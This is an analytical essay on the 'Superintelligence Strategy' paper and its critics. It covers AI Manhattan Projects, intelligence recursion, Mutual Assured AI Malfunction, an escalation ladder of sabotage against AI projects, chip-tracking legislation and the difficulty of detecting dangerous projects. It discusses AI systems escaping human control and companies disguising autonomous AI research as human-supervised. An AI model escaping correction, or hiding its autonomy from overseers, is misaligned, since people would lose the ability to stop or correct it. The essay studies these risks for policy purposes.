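# Superintelligence Strategy: the case against a Manhattan Project for AI, and its critics

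## Why the authors expect an AI Manhattan Project to backfire

An AI Manhattan Project, named after the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, is a government-led crash programme to build superintelligence before any rival state does. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX Rating", which gives defence orders top priority with suppliers, for the goods those companies need. The journalist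 Garrison Lovely, writing in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the Commission's evidence for the programme "threadbare".

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues against such a project. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call for American chip factories and AI-enabled weapons, but they object to one state trying to leave all the others behind in AI.

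Superintelligence Strategy argues against a somewhat larger project than the one the Commission proposed. It describes a compound in the American desert, staffed by top researchers and supplied with AI chips by government order, whose stated goal is superintelligence and power over every rival. The Commission's recommendation covers contracts and supply priorities and doesn't mention a compound or a monopoly. The paper is fair about the Commission's goal, since the Commission defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

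### The argument

The case against the project comes down to four premises.

1. Sole possession of superintelligence could give a state a strategic monopoly: power so far beyond all rivals' that even their nuclear weapons no longer protect them.
2. A project whose AI escapes human control endangers every state, including those that had no part in it.
3. Rivals therefore lose if the project succeeds and lose if it fails, so they will act before it finishes.
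4. The project needs a facility so large that its owner can neither hide nor protect it.

If all four hold, the bid for supremacy brings on sabotage or a wider confrontation.

The premise about monopoly depends on what a superintelligence could invent. A cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure all at once would let its owner bully other states, but their nuclear deterrents would survive. A strategic monopoly would require a way to overcome those deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this might come from sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose nuclear submarines, a means of finding every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops whatever the other side has left. Other analysts doubt that even a superintelligence could achieve these.

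"Superintelligence Strategy" supports its claim that rivals would act first with two examples from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both would have been preventive attacks, meant to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Nobody carried out either one, so the examples show that the temptation is real but not how often states give in to it. The argument that rivals will act because they lose either way also assumes that acting would harm them less than waiting. The paper holds that it would, because a rival can choose from measures ranging from quiet tampering to missile strikes.

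Satellites would easily spot the facility, and no current defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still reach it. "Superintelligence Strategy" adds that a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

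### Intelligence recursion and the risk of losing control

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. The most likely way for a crash programme to lose control is through intelligence recursion, in which many AIs do the research and design the next generation without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from today's use of AI to assist people who still run the research. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible in the work AI coding agents now do for AI developers.

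"Superintelligence Strategy" illustrates recursion with simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer has one AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace, and makes 10,000 copies of it. Nominally, that is the labour of a million researchers. The authors assume that AI development speeds up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of development into a year. They do not derive the tenfold figure, but it is far enough below a million to leave ample room for delays that extra researchers cannot shorten, such as experiments waiting for computing time.

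A recursion that kept up its pace could lead to superintelligence, which is why it attracts a state seeking a strategic monopoly. "Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that if people start one at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Safeguards on current AI systems are only partly reliable, and nobody can test the later stages at full scale without risking the loss of control that the test is meant to prevent.

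A government might go ahead regardless. Officials who once said "Better dead than Red" accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than lose to an adversary, and Superintelligence Strategy predicts that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control for the same reason. This is a conjecture about how people would behave under pressure. The paper contrasts it with the original Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what chance of that would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, and the test went ahead. A 10 per cent risk would be more than thirty thousand times Compton's limit.

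Hendrycks and colleagues place this exchange after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when the pressure of the race had gone. That may understate Compton's caution. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote him from a 1959 magazine article as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The remark suggests that he would have held to a strict limit on that risk even before the war was won.

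### What could happen to an American project

Superintelligence Strategy lays out the possible outcomes of a US project in a branching diagram. In one branch, almost everything goes well for Washington. The project outpaces China, no rival disables it, and the Americans start an intelligence recursion and keep it under control. But the recursion stops short of superintelligence and yields no superweapon, so global power shifts little. Beijing still condemns the bid for a strategic monopoly as a severe escalation, and Washington faces the diplomatic consequences of seeking dominance without having achieved it.

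In this branch, rivals respond to the project's aim whatever it produces, a possibility the four premises leave out. Other paths follow from the premises: a rival cripples the project midway, the recursion escapes control, or it delivers superintelligence and the other powers face the monopoly they most wanted to prevent. The outcome supporters hope for requires every step to go right and rivals to stay passive throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the "typical" outcome and the death of all humans the worst foreseeable one. No state has yet run such a project, so "typical" can only express their confidence in the premises.

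### The strategies the authors reject

A government could instead adopt a hands-off strategy and require nothing of AI companies, not even tests for weapons-related capabilities. Chip makers would sell to any buyer, including adversaries, and developers would keep publishing the weights of advanced models (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI) for anyone to download. Supporters of this strategy believe that AI favours defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI favours attackers in the two areas they fear most: an engineered pathogen can spread faster than anyone develops a cure, and power grids and water plants may run unpatched software for years or decades. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. Their case against openness is therefore stronger for biology and neglected infrastructure than for AI capabilities in general.

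Superintelligence Strategy also rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers halt development either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous capability such as hacking. It objects that armed forces want those capabilities. It also argues that because no means of verification exists, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own, and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. The paper mentions an international consortium modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but gives no argument against it, noting only that it has drawn less interest from policymakers.

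### The Manhattan Trap

The best reply on behalf of a moratorium was already in print in *The Manhattan Trap*, which Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, finished in December 2024. They agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a race would be disastrous, but they reach that conclusion by granting the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence gives its first developer a military advantage great enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, and that states understand this and put their survival first.

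They derive three dangers from those assumptions. The first is war. A country could race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries did not understand what superintelligence means, if it could keep the work secret, or if its adversaries thought they might win. But adversaries who do not understand superintelligence are not racing, which removes the reason to race. Secrecy is implausible for a project of that size. And a race close enough to give adversaries hope leaves no time to spare for safety. The second danger is loss of control. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves so fast that nobody can catch up, which also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. The third danger, which plays little part in Hendrycks and colleagues' case, is domestic. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies,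 which would make a coup far easier.

As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage, while Katzke and Futerman want an agreement. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, shown here for the state choosing the row, show the difference.

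| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Let *t* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*t* on average, and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + *t*, so restraint is better whenever *t* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers even poor verification could be enough, since it would only have to raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back above that level. This answers the objection that a treaty without reliable verification must be ineffective.

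The result is sensitive to the value of 2 given to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need even odds that its rival was holding back before it did the same, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In another example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards either event as the worst possible outcome, so it builds, although it is 80 per cent confident that China would have held back. The example leaves out war and domestic upheaval, so a controlled American superintelligence looks as good as mutual restraint. Whether a treaty could survive on modest trust depends on whether leaders take those other dangers seriously. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also suggest that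 self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium.

There is also some tension in Hendrycks and colleagues' position on verification. They hold that satellites would easily spot a superintelligence project, and Katzke and Futerman use the same point to argue for a treaty, since rivals who can see a facility well enough to attack it can at least begin to check it. A satellite shows the building but not what runs inside it, and Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make an agreement harder to police. On enforcement, they think the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep states to their word, so both schemes rely partly on fear of attack.

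### Whether any government has begun such a project

The nearest American candidate for an AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission. In his order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, President Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and declared that America was in a race for technology dominance in AI. The order calls for a computing platform for science. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific datasets, train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The fields listed include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and it provides for international scientific collaboration. McKenzie (2025) reported that the department aims to double the productivity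 and impact of American scientists and engineers within ten years.

By July 2026 federal agencies had spread commitments of over $5 billion across 278 projects, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. By comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues put the original Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of US GDP, which would be about $120 billion in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Still, the order provides for computing able to support "large-scale model training", and a suspicious rival might wonder whether that capacity could also be used to train other models.

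Official vocabulary has since made matters more confusing. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which uses the new term for AI of any kind, announces a race for "Super Intelligence" and lists Genesis as its flagship science programme. In early October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts, but he did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. Neither the Genesis order nor that announcement sets up a programme to build superintelligence before a rival does, though a secret programme would not appear in public documents.

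Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way, aiming eventually at superintelligence. Their premises don't require the state to own the data centre, so a rival could fear a company's project for the same reasons.

Rendall and colleagues find that Beijing is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. This claim has weaker support than a published order would provide, because they cite English-language commentary and no Chinese government documents. They also judge the American posture inconsistent, since Washington talks of winning a race while it loosens export controls on advanced chips. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

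## How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standoff in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate with devastating force. They believe the major powers are already in this situation. Each can spy on and damage the others' AI projects, and would have good reason to do so if a project threatened to give its owner a strategic monopoly or to escape human control. The standoff doesn't depend on a treaty, because a government that recognises the situation will expect rivals to sabotage a crash programme before it finishes.

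A single frightened rival could sabotage a state's project, so reassuring most of the others wouldn't make it safe. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even allies would have grounds for alarm if the project relied on an intelligence recursion. Some critics call the threat of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the coercive act. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp what it could do, just as MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

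### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of hostile steps, from spying to open war, that both sides can recognise. The paper's example starts with espionage, in which intelligence agencies watch a developer's communications, devices and facilities to learn how dangerous the project is and where it is vulnerable.

The next rung is covert sabotage, in which the attacker interferes with the training process or the hardware, perhaps with an insider's help, so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may blame bad luck. In the paper, this rung also includes the theft of model weights, which doesn't damage the model but can eliminate its owner's lead.

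An overt cyberattack does visible damage, such as shutting down a data centre or the power plant that supplies it. The next step up is physical strikes on the same targets, which the paper considers probably unnecessary. The highest step is wider hostilities, which include attacks on many data centres at once and threats against things unrelated to AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

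Sabotage and strikes work through deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Threats against other assets add deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond that failure. Superintelligence Strategy relies mostly on denial, with punishment as an option for a state that doubts it can stop the project directly.

### Why a project could not protect itself

Hendrycks and colleagues consider the obvious defence, building underground, prohibitively slow and expensive, though they don't give a source for their estimates of the extra years or cost. The money would come out of the budget for AI chips. Engineers would also have to cool the world's largest supercomputer below ground, and enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

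Rivals could also use the long construction period to sabotage the site or threaten the owner's other assets, long before the machines went online. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A developer could reduce each of these weaknesses, but the work would slow it down in a race that depends on speed. Some critics still think hardening is the better strategy.

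### Where the comparison with MAD stops

MAD depends on retaliation, so each side needs a way to tell who attacked and weapons that would survive a first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks both, along with other features that made nuclear deterrence reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. A rival disables the project because it sees a threat coming, so it needs no second-strike force. The project's owner doesn't need to know who did it either, because the sabotage stops the project regardless. They call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The more usual term is preventive attack, since the project's owner has not yet attacked anyone and may be years from being able to.

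The reply deals with retaliation and attribution, but a preventive threat still depends on detecting the project in time and on the sabotage working. Anonymity is also a problem because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use mild sabotage to signal growing alarm. Anonymous sabotage can stop a project, but it usually can't serve as a warning, since the victim may mistake it for a software fault or not know whose demands to meet.

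MAIM would operate alongside MAD, but its aim is more modest. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to hold for generations.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Nuclear deterrence took deliberate upkeep, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar maintenance for MAIM.

All sides would first need to know the escalation ladder. Otherwise a state whose data centre suffers a cyberattack might take it for the start of a war. Governments would also have to indicate their red lines, the thresholds that trigger a response when crossed. The paper's clearest candidate is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a threshold because it is too vague to guide anyone, but they don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack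 on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. This suggests that an inexact red line can deter, though there may be other reasons why nobody has taken down the American power grid.

Superintelligence Strategy also recommends that states improve their cyberweapons against AI projects, so that a government can try to stop one without firing missiles. In case missiles are fired anyway, it recommends building data centres in remote places, just as Cold War planners put missile silos far from cities.

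The advice against fortification comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so both agreed to stay vulnerable. For AI, the worry is that a rumour of a hardened site could convince a rival to attack before the site is finished. A formal understanding not to build such sites would remove that pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that built one anyway would at least reveal its intentions.

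Rivals also need to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, or they may sabotage data centres that only run consumer products. The threat of attack gives them leverage to demand inspections. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Superintelligence Strategy suggests that AI inspectors could eventually check a site without exposing its secrets.

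The last measure is a joint off-switch, which the paper mentions only in a single sentence. Presumably several states would be able to halt a project under rules agreed beforehand, so that no state had to attack alone. The authors don't say who would control the switch or how it would work. It completes a set of four tools:

| | A state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning about a project** | Espionage | Verification |
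| **Stopping a project** | Sabotage | Joint off-switch |

The tools in the left-hand column exist already. Most of the maintenance programme is an attempt to move states towards the right-hand one.

### Prediction or recommendation?

Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM describes how states will behave or how they should. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities. They say they are analysing a dynamic that may soon exist, much as Cold War writers analysed MAD without calling for nuclear war.

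Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is both a description and a recommendation, since *Superintelligence Strategy* also tells states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks and leave data centres unfortified. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* describes the paper as "a call to action". A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article concedes that the distinction could have been clearer. According to the commenter, the descriptive claim is that states can cripple large AI projects and have a motive to do so, and the normative claim is that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability even if technical change, such as training on fewer or more scattered chips, begins to erode it.

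MAIM seems best read as a prediction with a policy built on it, and a reader can accept the prediction but reject the policy. The appendix's denial has also become harder to defend since Hendrycks and Khoja suggested that states answer a determined racer with "escalating interventions". MAIM, as they now describe it, could involve a fair amount of sabotage, whereas MAD succeeds only if nobody carries out the threat.

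### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Deterrence works on governments that weigh the consequences of their actions, but it may not work on the terrorist groups and small pariah states that Hendrycks and colleagues call rogue actors. The strategy's second part, nonproliferation, is therefore meant to limit what these actors can do. It also protects the standoff between the great powers, because an escalation ladder they both understand is little use if an extremist group acquires a large stock of AI chips.

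*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips actually on site, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with several known landmarks. The signal delays would locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The paper also proposes that a chip shut itself down if it crosses a forbidden border. The authors don't expect these measures to stop all smuggling.

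Model weights need protection too, because nobody can recall them after publication. Superintelligence Strategy deliberately sets a limited standard, under which developers should be able to keep out well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to release a model on principle, but not necessarily a superpower. The paper argues that keeping out a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. It would also raise the risk of escalation under MAIM, because rivals would have to guess what was inside a laboratory that their intelligence services could not penetrate. For models with the skills of an expert virologist, the paper proposes an international ban on releasing the weights.

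Developers would train the models they offer to the public to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and verify the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need sensitive capabilities. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their AI to cause a catastrophe. The authors expect each layer of protection to fail sometimes. They also see nonproliferation as a temporary way to gain time to stockpile protective equipment and repair weak infrastructure.

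### Chip tracking in 2026

Chip tracking has come closest to becoming law. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server company Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose location signals, site inspections or another method.

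Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original bill set the deadline at 180 days. She also objects to the bill's "periodic" inspections, because surprise visits would give owners less chance to move chips beforehand. The bill makes records of each exported chip's location and user optional, though they are central to what Hendrycks and colleagues want. It also leaves out their idea of chips that disable themselves. As the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out in the bill's defence, the bill states that it cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

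Verifying the location of chips appears to be technically workable. Developers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delay using Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the mandates were feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already sells a tool, announced in December 2025, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres.

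The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It favours a central system of location signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It finds that such a system would be affordable and would make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

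By July, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed on December 3. Congress had not yet passed the package, and leaders expected to release its text within days. A separate measure to reward people who report illegal chip exports passed the Senate in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

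These bills are mainly about China, and one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop smuggling to China, but their main reason for tracking chips is to keep them from terrorists, and they hope Beijing will come to guard its own chips for the same reason. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet collapse. Tracking could serve both purposes, although China may be slow to copy a system built to keep chips away from it.

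### Competing in other ways

The strategy's third part, competitiveness, gives states something to compete over besides superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about Taiwan, on which the West depends for its high-end AI chips. They report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at 10% or more. An invasion would hurt the West's AI industry more than China's, because China has been spending heavily on its own chip factories. They therefore want governments to subsidise domestic chip factories, even though their chips would cost more. They also want easier immigration for AI scientists.

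*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that adopting a military technology can matter more than inventing it. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it more effectively in the Second. The paper recommends securing the supply of drones, which now depends heavily on Chinese parts, and using AI more widely in command and in cyberattacks. It says humans should still approve any seriously escalatory action, because a small machine error could otherwise grow into a "flash war" before anyone could intervene.

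At home, the law would require AI agents to take reasonable care not to harm the public, to tell no outright lies, and to act loyally towards the people they serve. Each agent would carry an identifier linking it to a legally responsible person or organisation. These rules are meant to let an economy use AI widely without people gradually losing control of it, and have little to do with deterring China.

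The paper's advice to stay economically competitive also makes the standoff somewhat harder to maintain. Chips bought for economic growth can also train dangerous models, so a country that follows this advice may look to its rivals as if it is preparing to race. The more chips each side has, the more the standoff depends on inspectors being able to distinguish one use from the other.

### How the standoff would end

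Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that as existing AI spreads through the economy and makes countries richer, leaders will have more to lose from conflict and be readier for détente. While the standoff holds, a state that wants more capable AI has a reason to open its projects to inspection, because inspection makes sabotage less likely.

At that point, states could together begin the intelligence recursion that MAIM had prevented any of them from attempting alone. They would proceed slowly under multilateral supervision, tolerate little risk, and negotiate how to divide the benefits, and they could eventually produce a superintelligence. The plan therefore ends with the kind of international agreement that Superintelligence Strategy considers unworkable as a voluntary moratorium. The paper argues that the threat of sabotage would by then have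 given states a reason to accept verification and a means of enforcing the rules.

The paper gives no timetable for this and doesn't say who would supervise the recursion or could stop it. The authors' only guidance on how much risk to accept is that humanity should try to stay near the limit Compton set for the first atomic test.

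## Whether states could see a dangerous AI project in time

A state can sabotage a rival's project only if it finds out about the project early enough. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, doubts that this would happen reliably. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he draws on the academic study of deterrence to make a checklist of seven conditions for a successful threat:

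1. The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks the main problem with MAIM is in the first three conditions, which concern the red line. The other four concern the threat itself.

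### A line close to the danger

The paper's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research without human researchers. If that is the only practical route to superintelligence, the line meets the first condition, because no state could get there without crossing it. But Abecassis argues that the "breakout" distance is short, using nuclear analysts' term for a rapid move from permitted activity to a weapon. A company may legitimately run thousands of AI agents that write software. To begin a recursion, it might only have to switch those agents to AI research, in the same building and on the same chips. A rival would have to notice the change and respond before the agents got far.

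A government could set the threshold earlier, at models capable of automating AI research. This would gain time, but a model that is very good at programming is probably also useful for AI research, whatever its developer intended. The threshold would therefore cover many commercial models that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave alone. Developers also struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model can become considerably more capable with further training or better software around it. A foreign government would have to make the same judgements from a distance.

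A rival could also advance in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response, a tactic known as "salami slicing". Automating research suits this tactic because AI takes over the work gradually. A company might even keep a few people formally in charge while AIs did almost all the research, and deny that it was autonomous.

Abecassis also finds a circularity in the paper's plan for transparency. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to make rivals accept inspections. But a threat to attack any project that crosses the line has little force if nobody can tell when a project has crossed it, and telling may require the inspections. MIRI's essay considers threatening other things instead, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival accepts inspections. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

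The problem may be less circular than he suggests. A refused inspection is easy to observe, so a state could make refusal itself the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they argue that a rival who hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency has confirmed its hostile intentions. But an innocent developer also has reasons to refuse, chiefly to protect its trade secrets.

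### What a rival would be looking at

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises four further problems in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). One is that states may watch the wrong things. Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest signs of progress to see, but Arnold thinks that new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could be equally important. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies had spent on their leading models. DeepSeek attributed this partly to better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

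DeepSeek-R1 shows that intelligence agencies can miss an important advance. It is a weaker example of the danger that MAIM addresses, because the model roughly matched one that OpenAI had already released. A company that catches up cheaply doesn't threaten anyone with a strategic monopoly, though the leader might if it used the same methods.

A breakthrough could also happen so fast that its owner would use it or lose control of it before a rival's analysts clearly understood what was happening. Arnold's extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days. Espionage and inspection would be of little use on that timescale.

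The work is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some of them across several sites. Their security is so lax that China may find it easier to monitor American projects than the United States does to monitor Chinese ones. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. One side could therefore be much better informed than the other, making the standoff less mutual than its name implies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help in "the far future", when development needs less centralisation. Arnold objects that these tools may not exist until after AI has passed the thresholds that matter.

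Finally, spying on a rival can provoke it. Information that shows how close a laboratory is to superintelligence would also help the spy's country build it, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. The rival has good reason to respond with secrecy, or with false reports that understate its progress.

### The cost of a mistake

Arnold warns that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a powerful new architecture. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence gathering.

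Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 100 large AI sites and that 2 of them are truly dangerous. Its rival's analysts flag 90 per cent of dangerous sites, and they wrongly flag 10 per cent of ordinary ones. On average, they would get these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous sites** | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| **Ordinary sites** | 9.8 | 88.2 | 98 |

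Only 1.8 of the 11.6 alarms, or about 16 per cent, would be correct. A government that attacked every flagged site would hit more than five harmless ones for each dangerous one. If the analysts' errors were independent, it would also have a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous sites.

The analysts could check each flagged site a second time. If the second check were independent and had the same error rates, about 62 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the chance of missing at least one dangerous site would rise to 34 per cent, because the second check would clear some dangerous sites that the first had flagged. A stricter standard of proof therefore reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing dangerous sites, and reducing both errors requires better information.

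The real numbers could be very different. A false alarm also does much less harm if the response is closer surveillance or a request for an inspection, and the escalation ladder starts with espionage. The danger is greatest if governments believe they have no time to check the evidence again.

### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion is a usable red line because disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation by themselves. By their account, Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. They answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to intervene. If there were too little time, they add, the same inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines.

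Hendrycks and Khoja compare their inexact red lines to legal standards. Courts apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly, and people still adjust their behaviour. States could begin with a vague line and clarify it as they keep discussing particular developments.

This defense of vague threats deals better with the third condition on the checklist than with the second. Its example of a successful vague threat is the American deterrent against attacks on the power grid. A rival may not know how large a blackout would bring retaliation, but both sides would know that a blackout had happened. With AI, a state may be unsure whether its rival has done anything at all, and a vague threshold for retaliation doesn't help it find out.

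Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with the spying and sabotage they can already carry out alone, and to come to prefer inspections to an all-out race. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that their argument is circular, if espionage works well enough at the start. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would. They write that at most companies a spy needs only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

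Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve any state's intelligence on rival projects. But MAIM depends on that intelligence more than some alternatives do, because governments would have to decide which projects to attack.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

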